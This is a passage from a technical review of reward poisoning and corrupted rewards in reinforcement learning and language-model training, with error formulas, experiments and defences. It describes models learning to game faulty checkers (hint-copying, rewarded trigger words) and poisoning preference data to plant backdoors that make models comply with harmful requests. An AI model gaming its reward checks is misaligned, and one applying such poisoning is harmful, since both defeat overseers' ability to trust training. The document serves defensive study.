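Natural policy gradient held up about as well as Q-learning, which suggests that gradient steps alone don't make a learner fragile. The attack that cut the transformer's reward by more than half did no measurable harm to Q-learning, but that comparison is less relevant because the transformer doesn't make gradient steps while under attack. The number of samples could also explain the whole difference. The transformer infers the task from at most 200 recent steps, while Q-learning and natural policy gradient trained for 100 episodes before the researchers measured their performance, so they had far more rewards to average.

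The same paper tested PPO in a three-dimensional environment where the agent sees only images. Attackers reduced its average reward by about a third, from 124 to 84, even though they had been trained against other agents. This loss was much larger than that of natural policy gradient on the grid, but the task, the algorithm and the attacker's budget all differed, and there was no tabular agent for comparison.

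In *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026) tested tabular, linear and deep Q-learning. They disturbed the power supply or clock signal of the chip running the agent, which can corrupt rewards as well as stored values. They warn that their counts of successful faults can't be compared between the learners, because they searched for faults differently in each. In a simulated traffic-light controller that used tabular Q-learning, a single infinite value corrupted less than 4% of the table but made the total waiting time 148 times as long. An infinite value is so far out of range that this result is no guide to hidden corruption.

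Zhang and colleagues also attacked a deep Q-learning agent in CartPole. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning made the agent's performance fall much faster than a constant change of −1.1 to every reward did. To keep the attacker's problem manageable, the researchers froze all of the agent's network except the last layer. This left a linear model with fixed features, so the test couldn't show the effects of training a whole network, and it didn't include a tabular learner.

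Xu and colleagues attribute the success of their attacks on deep agents to too little exploration. They distinguish this weakness from the well-known sensitivity of neural networks to small changes in their input.

### A test that would settle the question

The simplest test would use a task small enough to learn with a table, such as the 50-state chain, but with rewards that are randomly 0 or 1. Researchers would collect one dataset and make a poisoned copy in which 1% of the rewards for each state-action pair are false, all in the harmful direction and within the normal range. They would then train a table, a small network and a large network on each version. Because the learners would share the same data, none could make the attack worse by avoiding certain actions.

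For each learner, the researchers would find the Q-value that differs most between the clean and poisoned runs and divide that difference by εR/(1 − γ). For a table of plain averages, the result can't exceed 1. A network that repeatedly scored above 1 would be magnifying the corruption, and one that scored below the table would be diluting it. The researchers would have to start both runs of each network from the same weights and repeat the pair many times, because a network's Q-values vary between runs even without an attack.

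The one-weight example suggests a harder version of the experiment, where the dataset has many samples from some states and few from others, and the attacker corrupts rewards only in the common states. If shared weights magnify the corruption, the largest errors should appear in the rare states. Researchers could then add prioritised replay, target networks and robust losses one at a time, to both the table and the networks, to see which changes the result. It would make sense to let the agents choose their own actions only after these tests.

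Final scores alone would probably not be enough. Panahi and colleagues compared replay methods for agents that chose their own actions on the 50-state chain, and the results for networks varied so much that 50 runs of each method were too few to tell the methods apart.

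## Do corrupted rewards average out when language models are trained?

Random errors in the rewards mostly average out when developers train language models, much as they do in a table of Q-values. But errors that depend on an answer's content often don't, because the model can learn to produce the answers that earn false rewards.

### Where the rewards come from

Developers have two main sources of rewards for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then trains on the reward model's scores. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with an answer key or by running code against tests. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The training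 method is often GRPO, which compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt.

When rewards can only be 0 or 1, a range check can't catch false passes or false fails, because both are in range.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors and describes four sources. The answer key may be wrong or incomplete, the program may misread an answer's format, the tests or the judge may be faulty, or the model may have enough access to tamper with the checker. An attacker could exploit the same weaknesses, although most of this research concerns accidental or simulated errors. Accidental errors are fairly common. In one audit the paper cites, four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted only 54% to 95% of a set of answers, although every answer was mathematically equivalent to the answer key.

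### When checkers make random mistakes

Suppose a checker passes wrong answers with probability p and fails right answers with probability q, regardless of anything else about the answer. A right answer then earns 1 − q on average and a wrong answer earns p, so the difference between them is

(1 − q) − p = 1 − p − q

With a perfect checker the difference is 1. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong answers earn 0.1, so the difference is 0.7. Right answers still earn more, but the model needs roughly twice as many samples to learn the same thing. Wrong answers earn more only if p + q is above 1. When p and q are equal, the difference is 1 − 2p, the same factor as for the two roads whose rewards an attacker flipped at random.

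The next table applies the formula to measured error rates. The first two rows come from Gupta and Joshi's survey. El Mansouri and colleagues measured the other three by giving reward models a mixture of correct and deliberately spoiled answers.

| Checker | Task | Wrong answers passed (p) | Right answers failed (q) | 1 − p − q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | maths | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
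| Language model as judge | maths | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | maths | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | maths | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | code | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

Even the worst of these is above zero, so if its errors were random, a model trained on its verdicts would still improve, but slowly.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested the prediction by training a three-billion-parameter model to write Python code while randomly flipping the test results. The model improved when 1 − p − q was positive, learned nothing when it was zero, and got worse when it was negative. Their theory also predicts that when 1 − p − q is positive, noise changes only the speed of learning, and the model reaches the same final accuracy as it would with a perfect checker.

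El Mansouri and colleagues proved that random errors always lower the accuracy at which training settles. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the two rest on different assumptions. El Mansouri and colleagues include a penalty, common in language-model training, for moving away from the starting model. Noise weakens the effect of the reward but not that of the penalty.

The size of this effect is easiest to calculate when training doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best compromise multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β) with a perfect checker and by e^((1 − p − q)/β) with a noisy one. If the starting model is right 20% of the time and β is 0.25, training settles at 93% accuracy with a perfect checker and at 80% with a noisy one where p = 0.1 and q = 0.2. With β = 0.05, both figures are practically 100%. The penalty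 therefore explains a lasting loss only when it is fairly strong. A training run of fixed length can also end with lower accuracy because the model learns more slowly with a noisy checker.

### What group normalisation changes

Subtracting the group's mean reward removes the constant p that noise adds to every answer's expected reward. In Dr. GRPO, random errors therefore shrink the average update by exactly 1 − p − q. In GRPO, they also change the standard deviation that the method divides by. El Mansouri and colleagues show that the average update shrinks by

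(1 − p − q) · (standard deviation of clean rewards / standard deviation of noisy rewards)

If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability s, the clean standard deviation is √(s(1 − s)). The noisy one has the same form, with s replaced by the chance of a pass, p + (1 − p − q) · s. For p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, this gives:

| Share of answers that are right | Update kept in Dr. GRPO | Update kept in GRPO |
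|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 23% |
| 5% | 70% | 45% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 95% | 70% | 36% |

GRPO divides advantages by the spread of rewards within a group of answers. With a perfect checker, rewards on a hard prompt hardly vary, so the rare right answers get unusually large advantages. Random errors make the rewards vary more, and the rare right answers lose most of that boost. The division can magnify a tiny false reward, but when rewards are 0 or 1 and the errors are random, it weakens the true signal on the hardest and easiest prompts.

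Random errors also produce updates where there should be none. If a prompt is so hard that all eight answers are wrong, a perfect checker gives eight zeros and the model learns nothing. With an error rate of p = 0.1, at least one wrong answer passes 57% of the time, and training then reinforces it. Over many prompts these mistakes have no common direction, so they act as noise.

The formula may also explain why false passes often do more harm than false fails. If a model is right 10% of the time, a checker that makes only false passes (p = 0.3, q = 0) keeps 43% of GRPO's clean update, while one that makes only false fails (p = 0, q = 0.3) keeps 82%, although 1 − p − q is 0.7 for both. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the two percentages swap. In the coding experiments of Rad and colleagues, even the model trained on clean rewards scored only 20.8. With 1 − p − q at 0.3, the score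 was 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false fails. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found a small difference in the same direction in maths. GRPO's average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 48.4% to 47.8% with a 10% false-fail rate, and to 46.8% with a 10% false-pass rate.

El Mansouri and colleagues found larger losses in their own tests. They trained small models on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH, using Dr. GRPO. The table gives the accuracy (%) of models trained without correcting for the noise.

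| Model and problems | Clean rewards | p = 0.1, q = 0.2 | p = 0.3, q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9 | 39.7 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | 24.9 |

The same error rates lowered one model's score by 2 points and another's by 13, so 1 − p − q indicates the direction of learning but predicts the final score poorly. In the one test of full GRPO with random errors, where p was 0.2 and q was 0.1, accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 78.4% to 75.7%. Some of the damage may come from the training set-up. Gupta and Joshi point out that the main experiments left out clipping, a standard limit on how far each update can move the model, and that restoring it in a short test raised the score under noisy rewards by about 6 points.

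### How much noise does training tolerate?

Published answers on how much corrupted rewards average out range from a great deal to very little, partly because studies use "noise" to mean different things. Lv and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. A Qwen model's score on a maths test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% on clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, where the formula gives a factor of 0.4 and so predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

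The effect of reward errors also depends on whether they affect all answers to a question or only individual answers. Plesner and colleagues, also in the survey, found that reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3 to 5 points. This is probably because a group of eight wrong answers still has eight equal rewards after a whole-group reversal, so GRPO learns nothing from it. Reversing only some of the rewards makes them unequal, which produces a false update.

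In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that training a model on wrong answers lowered its accuracy by 8.5% to 10% compared with training on correct ones. This was no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in the required format. A key filled with random numbers left the model worse than it had been before training. Some researchers had reported in 2025 that a model trained on an entirely wrong answer key could come within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang rechecked that key, found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, and removed these before training on the rest.

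With an incorrect key, one particular wrong answer to a question always passes and the right answer always fails, unlike with random flips. If we compare those two answers, p and q are both 1 and the factor is −1. Collecting more answers to the same question makes the false signal clearer. In Zhu and Kang's main test, the wrong answers in the key were the model's own earlier mistakes, so it already tended to give them. The model earned 149% more reward on average during training with the wrong key than with the correct one.

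They then studied accidental human errors. In a random sample of 600 exercises in turning questions into database queries, 62% contained errors. Models trained on the original sample were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on a corrected version, and this held for models with up to 685 billion parameters.

What a model learned before reinforcement learning also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with wrong answers for up to 90% of the prompts. Llama's results in maths and Qwen's on graph problems got worse once half the answers were wrong. The Qwen models' earlier training had included much more maths, and noisy rewards harmed their results less in maths and science. Llama's training rewards were nearly as high with wrong answers as with right ones, which suggests that it was memorising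 the wrong answers instead of averaging them out. The study had no tabular learner for comparison, though.

A good score after noisy training is weak evidence that the errors averaged out, because the model may already have been able to solve the problems and needed only a little training to use the right format.

### Errors that training can seek out

The formula assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. Real checkers' errors have causes, so they tend to cluster. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that the main analyses of noisy rewards all assume errors are independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight answers to the same prompt, though some of this may only reflect the prompt's difficulty. By the usual formula for clustered samples, eight verdicts with that correlation provide about as much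 information as 1.7 independent ones.

Clustered errors would still average out over enough prompts if the model couldn't influence them, but they are a serious problem when it can. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when it works through a problem carefully and 5% of the time when it guesses. If the checker randomly passes wrong answers with probability p = 0.1 and rejects right ones with probability q = 0.2, careful work gets an average reward of 0.52 and guessing gets 0.135, so careful work is still rewarded more. Now suppose the checker makes no random errors but passes any answer that contains a certain word. Using the word gets a reward of 1, while careful work without it averages 0.6. If only one answer in a hundred contains the word at first, the checker's overall error rate is about 1% or lower. But the better the model estimates its average rewards, the more reliably it will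 learn to use the word.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this on sums with decimal numbers. They trained two language models with a variant of GRPO and built specific faults into an otherwise perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi report the accuracy figures below, which are the share of sums the model got right after training.

| Checker | Accuracy | Course of training |
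|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 85.6% | steady improvement |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | stops improving early |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | collapses |

The model rewarded for starting its answers with "Certainly" kept much of its skill because it could still do the sum properly after that word. When the reward was for including "python", the model wrote computer code it couldn't run and then made up a result, a way of answering that was incompatible with getting the sum right.

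In the same experiments, random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly just delayed learning. A fault that failed right answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid the format. The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. One checker that accepted near misses in a lopsided pattern caused a collapse, while a symmetric version that accepted more wrong answers only stopped the model from improving. The outcome depends on how often the model already produces the rewarded feature and how much more reward it earns by doing so. When a word triggered a false pass only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

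The same thing happens with accidental faults. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run with a language model as judge in which 94% of the answers ended up as the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. With another judge, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Other faults are harmless. In one coding study, incomplete tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but had almost no effect on how well the model wrote code.

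Error rates can also rise because the model has improved. In one case in the survey, a judge passed 32% of a weak model's wrong answers and 83% of a strong model's. A factor of 1 − p − q measured before training may therefore be much too high by the end of training.

### Rising acceptance and falling correctness

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) followed the whole process in a small experiment. A language model with half a billion parameters had to produce a 12-digit answer by replacing each of six digits with a pair of digits, according to a table of rules. The checker tested only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits but a mistake in the first ten, so copying the hint always produced a wrong answer that passed the check.

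Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on examples of correct solutions, copied hints, and answers the checker would reject. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, with eight answers to each of two prompts per round, or 320 answers per run. They repeated this with five random seeds and tested each trained model on 32 new prompts, with four answers to each.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
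|---|---|---|
| Answers the checker accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct answers | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Accepted but wrong | 39.1% | 97.2% |

Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five runs. A second mixture of training examples gave the same pattern, with correctness falling from 31.2% to 0.5%.

The formula for random errors would not have predicted this. At the start, the checker accepted 39.1 of every 69.5 wrong answers and rejected no right ones, so p was 0.56, q was 0 and the factor was 0.44, which means the model should have improved if the errors had been random.

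Copied hints and correct answers earned the same reward, yet the model came to favor copying. Moya and colleagues identify two causes. First, copies outnumbered correct answers among the accepted ones, so they contributed more to each update, and this effect strengthened as copies became more common. Second, because the weights are shared, a gradient step that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones can also make copies more likely than correct answers. This second effect can work in either direction, so hacking doesn't have to grow. In simpler simulations, correctness improved throughout when wrong answers initially made up 10% of the accepted ones, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and fell from the beginning when they made up half.

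The experiment involved reward hacking, not reward poisoning, because the model exploited an existing flaw and there was no attacker. The flaw was also easy to find, because the researchers had already taught the model to copy hints. The result therefore shows how fast training can amplify a bad habit, but it is little evidence of how often a model would discover one by itself. Still, someone who supplied the tests or the answer key could create a flaw like this on purpose, and the training program would receive only ordinary 0s and 1s.

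Moya and colleagues also proved that no one can detect such a flaw from the training record alone. If the checker gives the same verdicts, the record has the same distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or many are wrong. Everitt and colleagues used a similar argument for their mirror tasks.

### Unwanted content with a correct reward

A model can learn something harmful even if every reward is correct. Blagoev and colleagues studied decentralised GRPO, in which several participants generate answers, share them and train their own models on the combined set. A dishonest participant can share correct answers that also contain unwanted content. The checker passes these answers because they are correct, and since every token in an answer gets the same advantage, training reinforces the unwanted content along with the solution.

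In the main tests, dishonest participants supplied a quarter of the answers, and the honest participants' models usually picked up the unwanted behaviour within a few dozen rounds. The attacks worked in maths and, less reliably, in coding. In one version, the models learned to write needlessly long answers, which makes them more expensive to run.

Nobody altered a reward here, so this isn't reward poisoning, and there are no false rewards to average out. Averaging would help only if the unwanted content appeared as often in low-scoring answers as in high-scoring ones, and the attacker has no reason to allow that.

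### Poisoned preferences

In RLHF, an attacker can tamper with the human comparisons that train the reward model. Random tampering again has little effect, because reversing fewer than half of the comparisons at random doesn't change which answer most people appear to prefer. But if the attacker reverses only comparisons that contain a chosen trigger, the reward model can learn from a few false labels to reverse its preferences whenever the trigger appears, even in new answers.

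*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is enough to plant a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The models had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and learned first from example answers, then from human preferences. The attacker could poison either stage or both.

When the second stage used a reward model, neither attack worked alone. Poisoning 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect. Poisoning the example answers did plant a backdoor, but clean preference training then suppressed it. When the researchers combined the attacks, the backdoor survived in the larger models, although they report that the smallest one resisted it. Testing each stage separately would have made both attacks look harmless.

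The earlier results suggest that the combination works because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already sometimes produces. If a model almost never complies with harmful requests, a poisoned reward model has almost no compliance to reward. Poisoned example answers make compliance more common, and the false rewards can then sustain it.

With direct preference optimisation (DPO), by contrast, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, poisoned comparisons often produced the harmful behaviour by themselves. Poisoning 1.5% of them did so in 93% of tests, and dividing the same amount of poisoned data between the two stages raised this to 100%. DPO may be more exposed because the harmful answer is already in the data, so the model doesn't have to produce it first.

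Sanderson and colleagues regard GRPO with an automatic checker as robust to this attack because it uses no human preferences to poison. But an attacker can still poison other training data. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports a backdoor planted by poisoning only the prompts, with almost no effect on the model's performance during training.

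## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Several defences limit what an attacker can achieve by corrupting a small share of rewards, and some have little downside when nobody attacks. Most still fail if the attacker concentrates the corruption on an action the agent rarely takes, because the agent has too few uncorrupted samples of that action.

### Averages that resist extreme rewards

In 2024, Maity and Mitra illustrated the danger of unlimited rewards with a task that starts with a choice between left and right. Left pays d, right pays −d, and what follows is equally good either way. Suppose d is 1 and the attacker replaces 1% of left's rewards with −999 and 1% of right's with +999. Left's average becomes

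0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 999 = −9

and right's becomes +9, so the agent goes right. Larger false rewards would move the averages further, without limit.

Two other kinds of average resist corrupted rewards much better. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging, and a median takes the middle value. Suppose ten honest rewards for an action are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and the trimmed mean drops one value from each end.

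| Rewards | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One 1.0 becomes −999 | −99 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| The 0.7 also becomes −999 | −199 | −124 | 0.95 |

The trimmed mean fails once the false values at one end outnumber the values it discards there, so the defender needs to know roughly how much corruption to expect. False values can't move the median arbitrarily far while they make up less than half of the total.

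### Q-learning with a trimmed mean

Maity and Mitra built a trimmed mean into Q-learning in their 2026 paper. After each step, their learner does the following:

1. It adds the new reward to a stored list for that state-action pair.
2. It uses half of the list to set an upper and a lower cut-off, then averages the rewards in the other half that fall between them.
3. If the result is implausibly large, it uses 0 instead. The limit tightens as data accumulates, and during an initial period the learner uses 0 every time.
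4. It makes the usual Q-learning update with this average in place of the latest reward.

With high probability, the largest error in any Q-value is at most a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, plus a term of the order of

σ · √ε / (λ · (1 − γ))

Here σ is an upper bound on the standard deviation of the honest rewards, ε is the chance that any given step is corrupted, and λ is the share of steps spent on the least-visited state-action pair. The size of the false rewards doesn't appear, so an attacker gains nothing by making them enormous.

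The second term remains however much data arrives. Some of it is unavoidable, because the √ε lower limit mentioned earlier applies even to a learner that sees a reward for every pair at every step. In full, that limit is of order σ√ε/(1 − γ). The factor 1/λ makes the guarantee much weaker than this limit in large tasks. With 100 pairs, λ is at most 0.01. If σ is 0.5, ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the second term is then at least 50, ignoring a constant factor. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no Q-value can exceed 10, so the guarantee is uninformative.

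The theorem also assumes that the attacker can choose the false rewards but not which steps to corrupt. Each step is corrupted independently with the same probability, below one half, so most samples of every pair are likely to be uncorrupted in the long run. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the attack on the red and blue banners, where the attacker falsified every reward for the rarely shown red banner. If all of red's new rewards are false, its trimmed mean and median eventually become false too.

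On clean data, the learner improves at about the same rate as ordinary Q-learning, but it has to store every reward and needs λ and an upper limit on ε as inputs. If that limit is too high, the guarantee weakens accordingly. When the data comes from one continuous run, the version that Maity and Mitra analyse also uses only samples spaced at regular intervals, because neighbouring samples are related. In their simulations on small tasks, including grid worlds and a taxi problem, ordinary Q-learning made large errors under attack, while the robust versions came close to the correct values.

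### What trimming gains when rewards stay in range

A range check would stop the attack with rewards of ±999. Trimming has less to offer against in-range corruption, because the plain average is already wrong by at most εR when the attacker alters a fraction ε of a pair's samples. The guarantee for the trimmed mean is of the order of σ√ε. Leaving out constants, it is better than the plain average's only if

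σ < R · √ε

If 1% of a pair's samples are corrupted, the uncorrupted rewards for that pair would need a standard deviation below a tenth of the task's reward range.

Some tasks meet this condition easily. In the five-cell corridor, each move always earns the same reward, so σ is 0. A plain average would still be biased, but Maity and Mitra point out that when σ is 0, a median recovers the exact reward as long as fewer than half of the samples are false, so the lasting error disappears.

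But if an action's reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, σ is 0.5. Corrupting 1% of its samples shifts the plain average by at most 0.01, while the trimmed mean's guarantee allows an error of up to about 0.05. Trimming can't remove the false 0s because they are identical to the uncorrupted ones.

Trimming can also do harm when there is no attack. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 on 5% of tries and 0 otherwise. A trimmed mean that drops the top and bottom 10% discards every 1 and estimates the action's reward as 0. The median is also 0. In a task where success is rare, the defence could therefore discard the only rewards worth learning from.

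### Learners that don't know how much corruption to expect

Another group of defences changes how the learner explores. Their guarantees limit regret, the learner's total shortfall in true reward against the best policy.

Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, gave the first such guarantee for tasks with many steps per episode in which an attacker can corrupt both rewards and transitions. Standard learners explore optimistically, trying whichever action could still turn out best. Corruption in the early episodes can do them lasting damage because they use those episodes to decide what to try again. An alternative is to try all remaining actions equally often and eliminate those that prove worse. This works in bandits, but Lykouris and colleagues showed that in longer tasks its regret can grow exponentially with episode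 length.

Their solution combines the two approaches by running several learners side by side. Some draw conclusions from less data than others, and the more cautious learners correct the faster ones' mistakes. The method relies on dividing the episodes among the learners at random. A learner that handles one episode in 100 faces only about 1% of the corruption, as long as the attacker can't predict which episodes that learner will get.

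Later work reduced the amount that each corrupted reward adds to the bound on total lost reward. The figures in the table are for a million episodes, each with a total reward between 0 and 1, and leave out constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the task. A bound above a million therefore guarantees nothing.

| Guarantee | Growth of regret | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
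|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | (1 + C)√T + C² | 111,000 | none | none |
| Chen and colleagues | √T + C² | 11,000 | none | none |
| Wei and colleagues | √T + C | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

In the first row, C is the number of corrupted episodes; in the other rows, it measures the size of the corruption. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) removed the multiplication by √T. Its learner keeps testing policies that look poor, though less often, so a good policy can recover from heavy early corruption. The algorithm runs too slowly to be practical.

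Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, then replaced C² with C. They run several copies of a learner, each of which assumes a different amount of corruption. A copy that expects more corruption is safer but loses more reward to caution. A supervising program chooses among the copies at random and checks their results, so nobody needs to know C in advance. In a task that fits in a table, the regret is at most of the order of

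√T + C

or, if the best policy is ahead of the next best by a clear gap g in total reward per episode, 1/g + C. With no attack, C is 0 and the learner does about as well as a standard one. The omitted factors can be large, however. In one of the learners they build on, the number of states times the number of actions multiplies the C term.

No learner can avoid a loss of order C in every task. Suppose one of two actions always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the learner doesn't know which is which. For the first C episodes, the attacker makes both actions give 0, which changes one action's reward by 1 per episode and keeps every reward in range. The learner can't tell which action is better during those episodes, so for at least one of the two possible assignments of rewards, it loses at least C/2 on average. If the attacker can do this in a fixed share of all episodes,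 C grows in proportion to T and the average loss per episode does not fall to zero.

### Why a rare action is still a problem

The √T + C guarantee is compatible with the attacks that mislead efficient learners while altering few rewards, because the two use different measures of corruption. Wei and colleagues assume the attacker sets the rewards for an episode before seeing what the learner does in it. They count the largest change the attacker makes to the reward for any state and action, even if the learner never takes that action.

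In the banner example, an attacker who always sets red's reward to 0 changes its average by 0.8. This measure counts that change on every step, even though the learner shows red on only 5% of them, so C is 800,000 over a million steps. The guarantee therefore allows a loss of about 800,000, which offers no protection because the learner can lose at most 200,000, by always showing blue.

Chen and colleagues give separate bounds for the two kinds of attacker. If the attacker corrupts only rewards and must act before seeing the learner's policy, the bound is already linear in C. An attacker who sees the action first can save the corruption for the steps where it matters, and the bound becomes √T + C². This second bound is useful only while C is well below √T, which is 1,000 for a million episodes. It is consistent with Rangi and colleagues' result that a total corruption of about √T can be enough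 to control an efficient learner.

These guarantees are mostly theoretical. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* left the algorithms of Lykouris and colleagues and Chen and colleagues out of its comparison because such work usually lacks practical implementations or experiments. Neural networks add a further difficulty. Even in the simpler case where Q-values are weighted sums of features, the practical algorithm of Wei and colleagues has regret of the order of √((1 + C)T). With a million episodes and C = 1,000, that is about 32,000, compared with 2,000 at the better rate. Another of their algorithms keeps the better rate but needs too much computation to be practical.

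### Working backwards from a suspected attack

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* instead assumes that the attacker used the smallest-change attack described earlier, with some margin m. The defender sees only the poisoned rewards but can use this assumption to work out what the true rewards might have been.

Suppose an agent chooses once between A, which has a true reward of 1, and B, which has a true reward of 0. The smallest attack that puts B ahead by 0.1 lowers A's reward to 0.45 and raises B's to 0.55. The defender sees these two numbers. If an attack of this kind produced them, it lowered A's reward and raised B's by the same unknown amount x, so the true rewards are 0.45 + x and 0.55 − x.

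| Defender's choice | True reward | Worst case | Reward here (x = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B, as the data suggest | 0.55 − x | no lower limit | 0 |
| Always A | 0.45 + x | 0.45 | 1 |
| Each half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The defence maximises the worst case, so it chooses each action half the time. It recovers half of what the attack would have cost.

In larger tasks, the smallest attack leaves a recognisable pattern. It lowers an alternative policy's score only until that policy trails the target by m, so several alternatives may end up exactly m behind. The defender assumes the attack may have lowered any of these and chooses a policy whose score wouldn't fall if their true rewards were higher. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* proves that this policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. In a test with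 four states, the true scores were −0.42 for the attacker's policy, 0.03 for the defence's policy and 0.34 for the best policy.

The defence reduces the defender's reward if there was no attack. If the true rewards are 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B, a defender who suspects an attack with a margin of 0.1 still mixes the actions and loses 0.05 per choice on average. The defender can avoid this loss by considering only smaller margins, but then the defence does nothing against an attacker who uses a margin of 0.1. Attackers can therefore evade the defence by choosing a larger margin than the defender expects, but this requires larger changes to the rewards.

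How often the agent takes an action makes no difference, because the defender starts with a complete set of rewards and knows how the task works. But an online attacker who penalises only unwanted actions doesn't make the smallest overall change, so the exact ties the defence looks for may be missing. Random noise in the rewards can also hide them. Looking for approximate ties instead helped the defence cope with noise, but could make it perform worse when there was none.

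*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic) studies repeated rounds in which the attacker and defender both adapt. The defender learns which setting works best, and its total extra loss compared with always using that setting grows roughly as √T over T rounds. The paper also shows that defences that ignore the attack's structure and the poisoned rewards can lose a fixed amount per round against an attacker who learns.

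### Training against simulated attackers

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* trains the transformer from the earlier tests to withstand corrupted rewards. The transformer first trains on many tasks whose best actions are known. Each of 200 tasks then gets its own simulated attacker, which learns to reduce the transformer's true reward while the transformer learns to predict the best action from the corrupted record.

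They tested it on the five-action bandits described earlier, with a random 40% of steps corrupted. The table shows the total reward lost, with plain UCB repeated for comparison. The trained attackers learned to attack Thompson sampling rather than any of these learners.

| Learner | No attack | Random attack | Trained, non-adaptive | Trained, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 16 | 38 | 88 | 104 |
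| UCB with a trimmed mean | 16 | 32 | 80 | 80 |
| Transformer, no defence training | 12 | 37 | 62 | 82 |
| Transformer, trained against non-adaptive attackers | 14 | 40 | 30 | 81 |
| Transformer, trained against adaptive attackers | 21 | 41 | 43 | 36 |

Adversarial training seems to work best against the kind of attacker used in training. Training against non-adaptive attackers halved the loss under non-adaptive attack and did little harm on clean data, but it gave no measurable benefit against an adaptive attacker. Training against adaptive attackers reduced the loss under both kinds of attack, but it raised the loss without an attack from 12 to 21, and the 21 is uncertain by about 9.

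The trimmed mean helped surprisingly little, probably because so many rewards were corrupted. To guard against 40% false rewards, the learner drops the lowest 40% and the highest 40%. If the false rewards are all at the bottom, this removes them but also discards the highest two-thirds of the honest rewards. The honest rewards had a standard deviation of 0.3, so the remaining third would average about 0.33 below the true mean, a larger gap than the best action's average lead over the next best, which was about 0.17.

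Under the same attack on the 5 × 5 grid, the adversarially trained transformer earned a total reward of 268, compared with 144 for the original transformer. Without an attack, it earned less than the original, 267 compared with 307. In the three-dimensional environment, the adversarially trained transformer earned 105 to 117 under attack, compared with 84 for PPO. Without an attack, it earned 113 and PPO earned 124, but that difference is within the uncertainty.

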